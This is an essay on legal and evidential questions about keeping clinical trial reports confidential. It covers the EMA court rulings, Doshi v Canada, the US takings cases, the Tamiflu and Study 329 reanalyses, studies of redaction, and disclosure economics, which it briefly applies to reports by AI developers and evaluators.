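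Advocate General Gerard Hogan, who advised the Court of Justice on the appeal, sided with the companies. He thought EMA's release of the report could undermine PTC's exclusivity outside the EU, though he did not think the possibility of misuse alone made the report commercially confidential. Kelly and Ewert, whose law firm represented the companies, report in *Clinical Trial Data Are Presumptively Confidential, Opines EU Advocate General* (2019) that he recommended a general presumption that trial reports are confidential. Such opinions do not bind the court, and it did not follow this one.

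In January 2020 the court ruled against PTC and, in a parallel case, against MSD Animal Health, which wanted to stop the release of toxicology reports on a veterinary medicine. An agency may presume that a type of document is confidential, but it can always examine the document itself instead and redact what needs protection.

### What a company must prove about harm

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (2020) also summarises what the court requires a company to show. The company must identify the passages it wants to protect, describe the nature, purpose and scope of the data, and explain how releasing the data would harm its commercial interests in a concrete and reasonably foreseeable way. A general warning that someone might misuse the data is not enough.

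The company must also do this before the agency decides. PTC and MSD later gave the court witness statements, but the judges assessed EMA's decisions on the information EMA had at the time. A company that asks for total secrecy and saves its detailed arguments for the lawsuit is therefore likely to lose.

*Third-party Access to Documents of the EU Medicines Agency*, from the think tank cep, criticised the court for acknowledging the risk of misuse without acting on it. The criticism is partly fair, because a company can rarely know in advance which competitor will misuse a report. But the test doesn't require a company to name one. PTC could have named a country, explained why its regulator might accept the published report, and marked the tables an applicant would need there. The courts have yet to rule on such a claim when it is well prepared, so the 2020 judgments don't show that reuse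 abroad never happens or never matters.

### Doshi v Canada

In Canada, the dispute was over a researcher's freedom to publish. Peter Doshi, an academic at the University of Maryland, asked Health Canada for clinical study reports on human papillomavirus vaccines and the flu drugs Tamiflu and Relenza. The department would show him the reports only if he signed a confidentiality agreement. Doshi refused because he wanted to publish his analysis and let others check it.

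A 2014 Canadian law allowed the health minister to disclose confidential business information to people who work to protect public health. In *Doshi v Canada* (2018), the Federal Court found that Health Canada had unreasonably refused to give Doshi reports unless he signed a confidentiality agreement. The court reasoned that Parliament had passed the law partly to make drug regulation more transparent, and that a blanket demand for secrecy defeated that aim. It also found that the department had not given proper weight to Doshi's freedom of expression. The judge ordered Health Canada to release the reports without the agreement.

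The decision was based on the purpose of the law and the way the department used its discretion, so we can learn little from it about the commercial harm from reuse. Canada separately protects against reuse by giving an innovative drug eight years of market protection, and generic companies may not apply for approval during the first six. Canada kept both periods when it made most clinical information public by default in 2019.

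### Monsanto and the promise of secrecy

In the United States, a company can also argue that its secret data are property. The Constitution's Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. The Supreme Court applied this rule to safety data in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984).

Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data it submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register its pesticides. In 1978 Congress allowed the EPA to publish most safety data and, in some circumstances, to use one company's data when it considered a competitor's application. Monsanto argued that both changes took its property.

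The Court agreed that the data could be property, because Missouri law protected them as trade secrets. Whether the government had taken them depended largely on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it handed them over, so the answer varied with the date:

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law told it | Could it claim compensation? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Pesticide law gave no guarantee of secrecy or exclusive use | No |
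| From 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | The EPA would keep data marked as trade secrets confidential, and would not use them for a competitor without consent | Yes, if publication or use destroyed their value |
| From 1 October 1978 | The EPA could publish and use the data under the new rules | No |

Even for the middle period, the Court did not forbid publication. Monsanto's remedy was to claim money afterwards. The Court counted only the loss of an advantage over competitors as the taking of a trade secret. If published data reveal that a pesticide is harmful and customers stop buying it, the company has lost sales, but the government has not taken a trade secret.

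If a legislature guarantees secrecy to get companies to submit evidence, it may have to pay them if it later decides to publish. If it announces at the start that it will publish certain evidence, a company that submits that evidence in return for approval has a much weaker claim to compensation. A legislature that is unsure whether to publish could say that confidentiality is temporary or subject to review. New rules can apply only to new submissions, though the older evidence then stays secret or becomes expensive to publish.

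### Philip Morris and the missing benefit

*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) extended this reasoning to a case where the government had made no such promise. A 1996 Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to give the state a list of the additives in each brand, in order of weight. The state could publish the lists if it found that this could reduce risks to public health. The companies had kept these recipes secret for decades, and competitors could have used the lists to imitate their brands.

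A federal appeals court struck down the requirement as an unconstitutional taking. The lead opinion found that the companies could reasonably expect to keep their recipes secret even without a specific guarantee, because state law had long protected trade secrets. Publication would have destroyed that protection, and the state offered nothing of value in return, only permission to keep selling cigarettes, which the companies were already doing lawfully. The opinion also doubted that the state needed to publish every ingredient, including harmless ones, to protect smokers.

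Silence about confidentiality therefore does not always protect a later disclosure law. Such a law is more likely to survive a court challenge if it asks for evidence as part of a new approval, or gives the company some other real benefit, than if it demands the recipe of a product already on sale. The legislature should also be able to explain why the public needs each type of information. *Philip Morris* binds federal courts only in Puerto Rico and part of New England, and the judges in the majority did not all agree on the reasoning.

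In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins, the Supreme Court said that permission to sell ordinary produce was not a special government benefit that could justify taking part of the crop. It distinguished *Monsanto* because pesticides are dangerous products that need a permit. If a law makes AI developers publish technical details, the courts may have to decide whether permission to sell an AI system is a special benefit, as it is for pesticides.

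### Where the law bars reuse

The European judgments support the idea that a regulator needs to withhold less when the law bars reuse. The General Court repeatedly pointed to data exclusivity and market exclusivity when it rejected PTC's fears about competitors in the EU. Congress took a similar approach to pesticides in 1978. Companies got ten years of exclusive use for data on a new active ingredient. Competitors could rely on other studies less than 15 years old if they offered to pay, and an arbitrator set the price if the companies could not agree. The public could read the safety studies during these periods.

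To limit reuse abroad, the American law also barred the EPA from knowingly giving the data to companies that make or sell pesticides in other countries. Anyone who requested the data had to confirm that they did not work for such a company. This is a stronger safeguard than EMA's terms of use, but it still depends on people telling the truth, and it excludes many of the experts best able to find a mistake.

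These protections do little for details that would let a competitor replicate a product, because data exclusivity only stops a regulator from accepting an application, not a competitor from copying a manufacturing process. The General Court treated manufacturing information as needing confidentiality, and the pesticide law normally kept manufacturing processes secret even though it opened safety data to the public. The tobacco companies had no equivalent of data exclusivity. A competitor could have used their recipes without asking a regulator to rely on them, so only secrecy preserved the recipes' value.

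The protection also depends on a regulator that can refuse an application. Where companies can sell a product without approval, a legislature that wants more disclosure would have to restrict reuse in some other way, such as by letting companies sue competitors who use their published material.

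## Are excerpts and summaries enough for an independent review?

Researchers have sometimes judged a drug from summaries or excerpts and later obtained fuller records of the same trials. Two cases show in detail what the shorter documents left out: Tamiflu, a flu drug, and Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in teenagers. In both, the published account made the drug look better than the fuller record justified. Several larger comparisons give a better idea of how common the problem is.

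### Tamiflu and the 3,200 pages

Before the swine flu pandemic of 2009, the United States had stockpiled nearly $1.5 billion worth of Tamiflu. Health agencies expected the drug to shorten illness and keep people out of hospital. In *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports*, Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar (2012) traced most, and perhaps all, of the claims for these benefits to a 2003 pooled analysis of ten trials that the manufacturer, Roche, had run in the late 1990s. Only two of the ten had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, according to *Reporting bias in medical research* (2010), so doctors could read the pooled analysis but not most of the evidence behind it.

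The FDA knew of the same trials and reached a narrower conclusion. When it approved Tamiflu in 1999, it found that Roche had not shown the drug reduced complications, and it made the company say so on the label. It later cited Roche for claiming otherwise. The US health department nevertheless said Tamiflu would cut hospital admissions, and the EMA said it would reduce complications.

Cochrane, an international network of researchers who review medical evidence, had used the 2003 analysis in its own 2006 review. When its reviewers updated that work in 2009, they asked Roche for the underlying data. Roche replied that another group was starting a similar project and that the two might conflict. It also offered access under a confidentiality agreement that would have required the reviewers to keep all the data and the agreement's existence secret. They refused because they wanted readers to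 see where their figures came from. In December 2009 Roche promised in the BMJ, a medical journal, to release "full study reports" for the ten trials within days.

Roche then sent about 3,200 pages of excerpts, which left out the trial protocols and the full record of changes to them. A protocol sets out, before a trial begins, what the researchers will measure and how they will analyse it. Without one, a reviewer cannot tell whether the company picked its main outcome after seeing which result looked best. The reviewers did not immediately realise that the files were incomplete, and Roche later said it had thought they were satisfied.

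Over the following year Roche gave several more reasons for sending nothing else. It questioned the independence of some reviewers, objected that the reviewers had copied journalists into their emails, and said they already had all the data they needed. In April 2011 it argued that reviewing detailed evidence was the job of regulators. But EMA lacked full reports for at least 15 Tamiflu trials, apparently because it had never asked for them.

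The reviewers made more progress with EMA, which in 2011 released tens of thousands of pages in response to a freedom of information request. Although these were only part of the full reports, Doshi and colleagues learned from them that patients had suffered serious adverse events (such as those requiring hospital treatment) in trials whose published papers reported none. They also learned more about how many trials Roche had run. EMA had redacted very little, and the reviewers found no commercially sensitive information in what it sent.

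### What the full Tamiflu reports changed

In April 2013, Roche agreed to give the reviewers access to its trial data, PMLive reported. *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014) then analysed 20 Tamiflu trials with 9,623 participants. It also covered Relenza, a similar drug from another company.

In adults, Tamiflu shortened symptoms by an average of 16.8 hours, from 7 days to 6.3. It had no statistically significant effect on hospital admissions. It caused nausea in about 4 more patients in every 100 than a placebo did, and vomiting in about 5 more. The modest effect on symptoms was close to what the drug's supporters had claimed. The big change was in the findings on complications and hospital admissions, which governments had stockpiled the drug mainly to prevent. The British government alone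 had spent £424 million on 40 million doses.

The pneumonia results show why the reviewers needed more than results tables. Patients on Tamiflu reported about one fewer case of pneumonia for every 100 people treated. But the trials did not define pneumonia, and the difference was no longer significant in the trials that used a more detailed diagnostic form. Readers can learn how cases were diagnosed from the blank form for recording patients' data, but not from a summary that gives only the number of cases. This is a good argument for EMA's practice of publishing the blank form with each study report.

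Roche rejected the conclusions. In *Cochrane Acute Respiratory Infections Group's analysis is flawed in assessment of Tamiflu* (2014), it stood by its data and pointed to the decisions of 100 regulators worldwide. A Roche spokesman said that the reviewers had made major mistakes and had not used all the patient data available. The reviewers called this "disingenuous", according to Barry's *Tamiflu spat* (2014). In formal comments that October, Roche accused them of "basic errors" and of ignoring some types of data, according to *Roche feedback* (2014), a page from Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine. An assessment for the Science Media Centre (2014), a British press office for science, found the reviewers' claims broadly justified, with some problems of detail.

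The two sides disagreed partly about which patients to count. The Cochrane reviewers counted everyone in the trials, including people who turned out not to have flu. Doctors often treat patients before they know whether they have flu, so counting everyone is a fair guide to how the drug performs in practice. But Tamiflu acts on the influenza virus, and including people without the virus dilutes its apparent benefit. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (2016) describes a later pooled analysis, with funding from Roche, that also looked separately at patients with laboratory-confirmed flu. Among these patients, symptoms ended about a day sooner in those on Tamiflu, and 0.6% of them went to hospital, compared with 1.7% of those on placebo.

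The reviewers distrusted this subgroup because the trials identified infections partly from a rise in patients' antibodies, and they suspected that Tamiflu itself could affect that rise. If so, the patients counted as infected in the drug group would not be comparable to those in the placebo group. Doshi and colleagues had listed the subgroup's validity among the questions that outsiders could not examine without the study reports.

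A newer analysis, *Evaluation of Oseltamivir Used to Prevent Hospitalization in Outpatients With Influenza* (2023), found no significant reduction in hospital admissions. In its placebo-controlled trials, patients on Tamiflu had 0.68 times the risk of admission of those on placebo, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.39 to 1.17, which is consistent with either a large benefit or none. Few otherwise healthy people with flu are admitted to hospital, so even complete reports of these trials leave the answer uncertain.

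Doctors have also compared treated and untreated patients outside trials, including hospital patients. Some of these studies suggest that the drug saves lives, though critics have challenged their methods. According to CEBM's *Tamiflu as a treatment for influenza*, a *Lancet* editorial in May 2014 argued that such findings did not conflict with the Cochrane review. Full release didn't settle the argument over Tamiflu, but it let both sides argue from the same reports, so outsiders could check whether a particular choice of patients or outcomes explained the disagreement.

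### Study 329

Between 1994 and 1997, researchers at 12 psychiatric centres in the United States and Canada enrolled 275 teenagers with major depression and gave them paroxetine, the older antidepressant imipramine, or a placebo for eight weeks. SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, paid for the trial. A 2001 journal article by the psychiatrist Martin Keller and colleagues reported that paroxetine was safe and effective for adolescents.

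According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, a writer at a medical communications company drafted that article from a summary of SmithKline Beecham's study report. SmithKline Beecham then sent the article to doctors who were prescribing the drug to teenagers. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* (2016) recounts that New York's attorney general sued GSK for fraud in 2004, alleging that it had suppressed and misreported trial data. GSK later posted the study report and most of its appendices online.

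Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues reanalysed the trial in *Restoring Study 329* (2015). On a standard depression scale, patients improved by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo. This 1.6-point difference was smaller than the 4 points the protocol had set as large enough to matter to patients, and the differences among the three groups were not statistically significant. The other outcomes in the protocol showed no benefit either.

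These efficacy figures matched the company's own study report. The reanalysis reached a different conclusion because it kept to the outcomes in the protocol. The 2001 article also reported four outcomes that were not in the protocol, and only these had statistically significant results. According to the study report, the company added them in an analysis plan about two months before anyone learned which patients had received which drug. If so, nobody could have chosen them for their results. But the plan was not in the report, and Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for evidence of it without success. Anyone with the protocol and the study report could have found the problem with the efficacy claim without seeing individual patients' files.

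Safety was harder to check. The reanalysis found more harm each time the researchers moved to a more detailed source or a clearer way of classifying events:

| Source | Adverse events, paroxetine | Adverse events, placebo | Suicidal or self-harming patients, paroxetine | Suicidal or self-harming patients, placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 article | 265 | 207 | 5 | 1 |
| Company's study report | 338 | 277 | 7 | 1 |
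| Reanalysis of the study report | 481 | 330 | 11 | 2 |

Ninety-three patients received paroxetine and 87 received placebo. The reanalysis also counted events that occurred while patients were coming off the drug, which accounts for part of the increase.

Much of the rest came from how events were labeled and grouped. The company had mostly filed suicidal thoughts and acts under "emotional lability", a term that suggests mood swings. The 2001 article left out events that affected fewer than 5% of patients. It also combined psychiatric problems with headaches and dizziness in one "nervous system" category, which had 115 events on paroxetine and 65 on placebo, a less than twofold difference. Without headaches and dizziness, the difference was about fourfold, with 61 events on paroxetine and 15 on placebo.

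### Remote access to the patients' forms

Le Noury and colleagues also noticed that some events in the study report's written accounts of patients were missing from its tables. They asked GSK for the case report forms, on which the trial's doctors had recorded each patient's progress. GSK provided forms for all 275 patients, about 77,000 pages, but only through a remote desktop. The system was so slow that one person had to read almost everything. The team managed to read the forms for 93 patients, about a third. It chose the 85 patients whom GSK listed as having left the trial and 8 more who the team knew had become suicidal. At least 1,000 pages were missing from these forms. One form lacked pages 114 to 223, according to an inserted page that gave no reason.

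The forms contained 23 adverse events on paroxetine that were missing from the study report's listings, 12 of them psychiatric. They also contained 17 missing events on imipramine and 10 on placebo. The listings left out 14% of the events on paroxetine and 13% of those on placebo, so the omissions alone did not make paroxetine look much safer compared with placebo. These percentages may not apply to the other patients, because the team chose to read the forms of those most likely to have had problems.

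The forms seem to have helped more in explaining why patients left the trial. After reviewing them, the team attributed five withdrawals from the paroxetine group to suicidality, while the company's list had attributed none. But most of the evidence on suicidal behaviour was already in the study report and its appendices, for readers who didn't rely on the labels. The patients' forms made the safety findings more precise after the study report had already changed the overall conclusions.

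There are also reasons to be cautious about the reanalysis. Le Noury and colleagues had to judge whether acts counted as suicidal, and they acknowledged that other choices would give different totals. They ran no statistical tests on the harms. They also declared that one of them had testified for people suing GSK over paroxetine, and that a law firm had paid another for work on Study 329. They reduced the risk of bias by classifying events without knowing which treatment each patient had received, getting GSK's approval for their analysis plan in advance, and publishing their data.

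GSK denied that the 2001 article was false or misleading and said it reflected the researchers' honest views. In *Response from the authors of the original Study 329*, Keller, Birmaher and colleagues (2016) also denied misreporting the trial. Later evidence gives the efficacy claim little support. *Antidepressants in Children and Adolescents* (2020) cites a pooled analysis in which paroxetine's effect on depression in young people was small and statistically indistinguishable from placebo.

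### How much the public sources leave out

Germany's agency for assessing medical treatments, IQWiG, routinely asks companies for full study reports. Its researchers could therefore measure how much was missing from journal articles and public trial registries, which list trials and sometimes their results. *Completeness of Reporting of Patient-Relevant Clinical Trial Outcomes* (Wieseler, Wolfram and colleagues, 2013) examined 1,080 outcomes that matter to patients, such as deaths, symptoms and side effects, from 101 trials, mostly of drugs for depression or diabetes. It counted an outcome as complete if the source gave enough figures to include it in a pooled analysis.

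| Type of outcome | Complete in study reports | Complete in public sources |
|---|---|---|
| All outcomes | 86% | 39% |
| Deaths | 100% | 53% |
| Symptoms | 78% | 30% |
| Quality of life | 57% | 20% |
| Serious adverse events | 88% | 51% |
| Side effects of special interest for the disease | 84% | 27% |

Unpublished trials explain only a small part of the gap. The researchers found no public report for 15 of the 101 trials. Among the other 86, the public sources were complete for 45% of outcomes, compared with 87% for the study reports. Publishing more trials did not close the gap. Of the 27 trials with study reports from 2005 to 2010, 25 had a public source, but those sources covered fewer than half of their outcomes completely.

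These figures measure missing results, and a missing result would not always change a doctor's mind. The sample also depended on companies' cooperation, and IQWiG did not receive a full study report for 62% of the trials in its assessments. Companies may have been more likely to send reports that reflected well on them or that were easier to find.

A summary can be much more complete if someone other than its writer decides what it must contain. *Timing and Completeness of Trial Results Posted at ClinicalTrials.gov* (2013) compared entries in the US government's trial registry with journal articles on the same 202 trials. Reporting of serious adverse events was complete for 99% of the trials in the registry and 63% in the articles. For efficacy results, the figures were 79% and 69%. The registry has a standard form for results, while authors and journal editors have more freedom over what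 goes into an article. The registry entries in IQWiG's sample were much less complete, but companies had not prepared them under the US rules.

### Antidepressant trials in the FDA's reviews

In 2008 the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues checked journal articles against the FDA's own reviews of 12 antidepressants. Companies seeking approval must report all their main trials to the FDA and submit the protocols before the trials begin, so they cannot easily hide a trial from the agency or change its main outcome afterwards. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that the comparison covered 74 trials and that results for 23 of them were unpublished. Nearly all the trials that the FDA considered positive were published as positive. Of the other 37, only 4 were published in a way that agreed with the FDA's conclusion.

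Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the analysis for four newer drugs, approved between 2008 and 2013. They found 30 trials with 13,747 patients. All 15 positive trials were reported accurately in journals, as were 7 of the 15 negative ones (47%, up from 11% for the older drugs). Companies left six negative trials unpublished. The other two appeared only in a joint article that stressed a positive combined result, obtained by handling dropouts differently from the original plan.

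The missing trials made the antidepressants look more effective in the journals than in the FDA's reviews, but the drugs beat placebo in both. For the older drugs, the difference between drug and placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's reviews. For two of them, nefazodone and mirtazapine, the effect was about 40% smaller in the FDA's data. For the newer drugs, the difference was 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the reviews, and that gap disappeared when Turner and colleagues counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

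Reporting probably improved partly because of new rules. From 2005, leading journals required researchers to register trials before starting them, and a 2007 US law made companies register many trials and post their results. But lawsuits and bad publicity over antidepressants had also given companies reason to be more open.

Turner's team was able to count the trials and catch altered outcomes from the FDA's reviews, without the companies' study reports. The reviews are summaries too, but the FDA reviewers who wrote them had seen the whole file and had no product to sell. This is a strong argument for publishing a regulator's own assessment.

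### Redacted protocols

Protocols seem to be essential for checking a trial's claims, but companies often redact them. For *Redactions in protocols for drug trials* (2018), Marquardsen, Ogden and Gøtzsche asked Danish research ethics committees for the protocols of industry trials that the committees had approved between October 2012 and March 2013. They received 17 with redactions and 9 without. Companies refused access in 5 other cases, and documents were missing in 3 more. Some companies took legal action to keep their protocols private, according to MDedge.

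The researchers checked 22 features of each protocol. Companies had redacted most heavily in the sections on:

- how they would define and analyse the outcomes, and deal with missing data
- how they would detect and analyse side effects
- when they could look at the results early or stop the trial
- who owned the data, and whether the doctors running the trial could publish it.

EMA would usually refuse to let a company hide several of these in a clinical report, including the endpoints and statistical methods. The redactions also differed widely between companies, and even between protocols from the same company. If companies had been protecting the same few kinds of secret, the redactions should have been more consistent.

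Gøtzsche said that the redacted protocols were "rather useless" for judging the ethics of the trials or comparing them with later publications, according to the Royal Society of Medicine's *Drug trial protocol redactions by industry sponsors exposed*. The researchers explained in a letter to The BMJ that the ethics committees had approved complete protocols and then allowed the companies to redact the copies for outsiders.

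Marquardsen and colleagues found no legitimate reason for any of the redactions. But companies had removed the text before the researchers saw it, so a few passages may have contained real secrets. The study also covered only 26 protocols from one country, so it can't show how common the practice is elsewhere.

Redaction has also become more common in leading medical journals, which often publish protocols alongside trial results. In *Projecting complete redaction of clinical trial protocols*, Bomze, Goldstein and Meirson examined 268 protocols for large, late-stage trials. None of those from 2010 had redactions, but 60.8% of those from 2021 did. The average amount redacted from the protocols of industry-funded trials rose from nothing to about three and a half pages. That is a small part of most protocols, but losing a few lines on how to count dropouts can matter more than losing pages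 of clinic procedures.

### Which missing material changed the conclusions

To assess whether a drug works, outsiders seem to need mainly a list of every trial, each trial's protocol, and the results for the outcomes in that protocol. A short document can hold all of this. In Study 329 and in the antidepressant comparisons, critics corrected the claims about efficacy without looking at individual patients' records.

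Reviewers need more detail to assess harms than to assess benefits. A trial usually has one or two main measures of benefit, but doctors may record hundreds of different complaints, and a company can group or label them in many ways. Even a study report can leave out rare ones. *Benefits and harms of Risperidone and Paliperidone* (2021) pooled trials of two related antipsychotic drugs using 35 study reports. In 22 of the reports, the company listed only adverse events that affected more than 5% of patients in some group, and in the other 13 the limit was 2%. A serious side effect in 1% of patients could therefore be missing from a report even if nothing was redacted. The researchers could look further because they also had patient-level data for nearly all of the trials.

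None of the conclusions changed because someone learned how a company made its drug. The Tamiflu placebo comes closest to an exception. An ingredient in a placebo can cause side effects, which makes the drug look safer by comparison. Doshi and colleagues needed study reports to examine this. They had to know what was in the capsules, but not how Roche made them.

Manufacturing details matter more for the safety of each batch. In 2018 regulators recalled many versions of the blood pressure drug valsartan because they contained a probable carcinogen, which had formed after a manufacturer changed its production process. Reviewers could not have discovered this contamination from old trial reports.

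Tamiflu and Study 329 are also a biased sample, so they show how a partial account can mislead but can't be used to estimate how often that happens. The Cochrane reviewers pressed Roche for years because they already doubted its claims. Le Noury and colleagues worked under an initiative that looks for abandoned or misreported trials. A reviewer who reads thousands of pages and finds that the published summary was accurate has much less to write about, and few people have heard of such cases.

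Turner's samples are better for judging frequency because they include all the relevant trials the FDA reviewed for each drug, whether or not anyone suspected a problem. Results varied a lot even among the four newer antidepressants. For vilazodone, the company published two positive trials and left five negative ones unpublished. For levomilnacipran and vortioxetine, the journal articles agreed with the FDA on every trial. Doctors could rely on the articles about those two drugs, but they needed the FDA's reviews to know that.

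## What can a reader infer from a redaction?

Readers who can't get the fuller record have to judge what the redactions probably hide. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, usually in the case of a company deciding what to tell investors or buyers. In most of their models, the company can stay silent but can't lie, which is roughly the position of a company that blacks out part of a genuine document.

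### If disclosure is free

Suppose many companies each sell a product whose quality lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Each company knows its own quality and can prove it for free. If all of them stay silent, buyers can only assume the average, 0.5, so companies above 0.5 gain by publishing. Once they publish, the average among the silent companies is 0.25, so those above 0.25 publish as well. The next cut-off is 0.125, and the process continues until only the worst company has no reason to publish.

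Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published this "unravelling" result in 1981. It holds only under strong conditions. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) summarises that disclosure must cost nothing, readers must be sceptical of silence, and they must know that the company has the information. If dossiers met these conditions, readers could assume the worst about every redaction, and regulators would hardly need to require publication.

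### If disclosure has a cost

In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia added a cost, such as the sales a company loses when a competitor learns a secret from its report. Call the quality v and the cost c. A company that discloses is worth v − c, while a silent one is worth whatever buyers assume. Buyers expect every company below some threshold t to stay silent, so they value the silent ones at the average of that group, t/2. A company exactly at the threshold does equally well either way:

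t − c = t/2, so t = 2c.

| Cost of disclosure (c) | Companies that stay silent | Average quality of the silent companies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Those below 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | Those below 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | All of them | 0.5 |

When disclosure costs more, buyers overrate silent poor performers by more. They value a silent company with a quality of 0.05 at 0.1 when disclosure costs 0.1, but at 0.3 when it costs 0.3, because the higher cost keeps better companies silent too. A company with a quality of 0.55 would keep only 0.25 after paying 0.3 to disclose, so it stays silent and buyers underrate it at 0.3.

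Publishing some passages would harm a company more than publishing others, so a reader should ask what a competitor could do with the missing words. A company has an obvious commercial reason to hide the temperature of a production step, so readers can infer little about the product from that redaction. A commercial reason for hiding the number of serious side effects is much harder to find. Where data exclusivity laws stop competitors from filing a company's trial results, the company has less to lose by publishing them, and readers can be more suspicious if it refuses.

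Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, make a related proposal for automated decisions about people, such as loan applicants. A company can publish how often its system makes mistakes, and for which groups, without revealing how the system works. They argue that if those figures look bad, the company should have to justify keeping the rest secret.

Unravelling can occur even when disclosure is costly. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) gives an example in which very bad results are fairly common. Wherever buyers place the threshold between silence and disclosure, a company at that threshold is at least one unit better than the average of those below it. If disclosure costs less than one unit, that company gains by disclosing, so no group of silent companies can last. Readers may therefore infer more from silence about a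 test for a catastrophic flaw than from silence about ordinary quality, provided they think a catastrophic result is a real possibility.

### If bad news costs more to publish

In the simple model, disclosure has the same drawbacks whether the news is good or bad. That may not be true of AI. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that finds evidence of a dangerous capability. A warning helps others prepare defences but also lets a rival infer how far the laboratory's research has got. The rival may then invest sooner, even though the warning proves that the danger is real. In Ding's model, voluntary warnings still reduce the expected risk of an accident if the laboratory's only reason to give them is to prevent a shared accident.

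If Ding is right about the signal, the most alarming findings can also have the strongest commercial case for secrecy. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) describes two motives for withholding information. Developers may withhold stress-test results because the results show weak safeguards. They may also have reason to hide how much computing power they devote to internal AI research, because a sudden increase could make competitors race. The redaction would look the same to an outsider under either motive.

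Companies also publish bad news much more often than the simple model predicts. Bertomeu and colleagues let each company have its own disclosure cost, which investors cannot see, and fitted the model to 19,060 annual observations of whether companies forecast their earnings. The average published forecast was 0.21 standard deviations above what analysts expected, while silence implied earnings only 0.11 below. The estimated costs varied so widely that investors could seldom tell whether a silent company had bad news or a high disclosure cost. These estimates assume that a company's cost is unrelated to its news, but the data cannot show whether that is true.

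### The odds for a single passage

A reader can roughly estimate the probability that a redacted passage is unfavourable to the company. Suppose that 30% of the passages in a file are unfavourable, and that the company redacts 80% of those and 20% of the others. In a file of 100 passages, it redacts 24 of the 30 unfavourable ones and 14 of the other 70. Of the 38 redacted passages, 24 are unfavourable, so the probability for any one of them is 24/38, or about 0.63.

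The redaction roughly doubles the probability that the passage is unfavourable, from 0.30 to 0.63, but more than a third of redacted passages are still harmless. The result depends on how much more often the company redacts unfavourable passages than others. If it redacted 80% of both kinds, the probability would stay at 0.30. A strict regulator could also bring it back to 0.30 by refusing enough redactions to cut the rate for unfavourable passages from 80% to 20%, the same as for other passages. EMA's rule that side effects are not confidential moves the probability towards 0.30.

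Nobody seems to have measured these rates for medicines or AI, but American business contracts provide some evidence. Listed companies must file their important contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and may redact passages that are both commercially sensitive and unimportant to investors. Dichu Bao, Yongtae Kim and Lixin Su describe their study of these redactions in *Do Firms Redact Information from Material Contracts to Conceal Bad News?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022). They used unusually heavy short selling, in which traders bet that a share price will fall, as a sign of hidden bad news.

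Companies requested more redactions in the quarter after unusually heavy short selling, even after the researchers allowed for the competition those companies faced. Those requests tended to precede poor results. Requests made when short selling was light tended to precede good results, which suggests that those companies were protecting real secrets. Readers with an independent source of information can therefore draw better inferences than if they treated all redactions alike.

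Until April 2019, companies needed the SEC's approval before redacting a contract. Redactions became 23% more frequent after that requirement ended, according to SMU's *Redacted* (2023). Profitable companies and those that spent heavily on research were among the most likely to start redacting, so many of the added redactions may have protected secrets. But the hidden passages probably mattered to investors too. *Do Companies Redact Material Information From Confidential SEC Filings?* (2022) found that share prices took longer to reflect information, and insiders traded more, after a redacted filing than after an unredacted one.

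### When a trusted reader has seen the full text

A regulator who has read the whole file can tell the public that no redaction affected the conclusion, and some external evaluators of AI models already publish statements like this. Such a statement makes it less likely that the hidden passages would overturn the conclusion, but they could still contain unfavourable results too small to change it.

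A trusted reader's report that the redactions hide nothing decisive is more reassuring if that reader rarely says the same about a bad file. Suppose the public starts with a 20% suspicion that the redactions hide something decisive, and the trusted reader clears 95% of sound files. If the reader wrongly clears only 10% of bad files, the suspicion falls to under 3%. If the reader is deferential or rushed and clears 75% of them, it falls only to about 16%.

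That error rate depends on the trusted reader's skill and on whether they notice when the file is incomplete, which the Tamiflu reviewers at first did not. If the company can block an unfavourable statement, the public will see only favourable ones, however careful the trusted reader was. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes an arrangement in which developers can request redactions but evaluators keep editorial control of the report. It also helps to know whose conclusion the statement refers to, because an evaluator may be confident in its own narrow finding that a model failed certain tests, while the hidden passages bear on the developer's broader claim that the model is safe.

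### Readers who trust silence or can only say yes or no

Unravelling starts only if readers treat silence as bad news, and many do not. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in an experiment in which one player could reveal private information to another or withhold it. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the other players were not sceptical enough about withheld information unless they got repeated feedback. The informed players guessed accurately, on average, how the others would react, so those who withheld information were often right to expect too little scepticism. A specialist who reads many dossiers and later learns how the products turned out may get enough feedback to become sceptical, but a patient who reads one report does not.

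Even a sceptical reader may put little pressure on a company if the reader can respond in only a few ways. Suppose disclosure is free and a hospital buys any product with an expected quality of at least 0.4. If every company stays silent, the hospital expects a quality of 0.5 and buys from all of them. A company with a quality of 0.9 gains nothing by publishing, so the unravelling never begins and the hospital also buys the products below 0.4. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) analyses the general case. Such situations are common because a buyer usually has to take a product or leave it. A regulator can avoid the problem by demanding the evidence before it approves anything.

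### Results the company may not have

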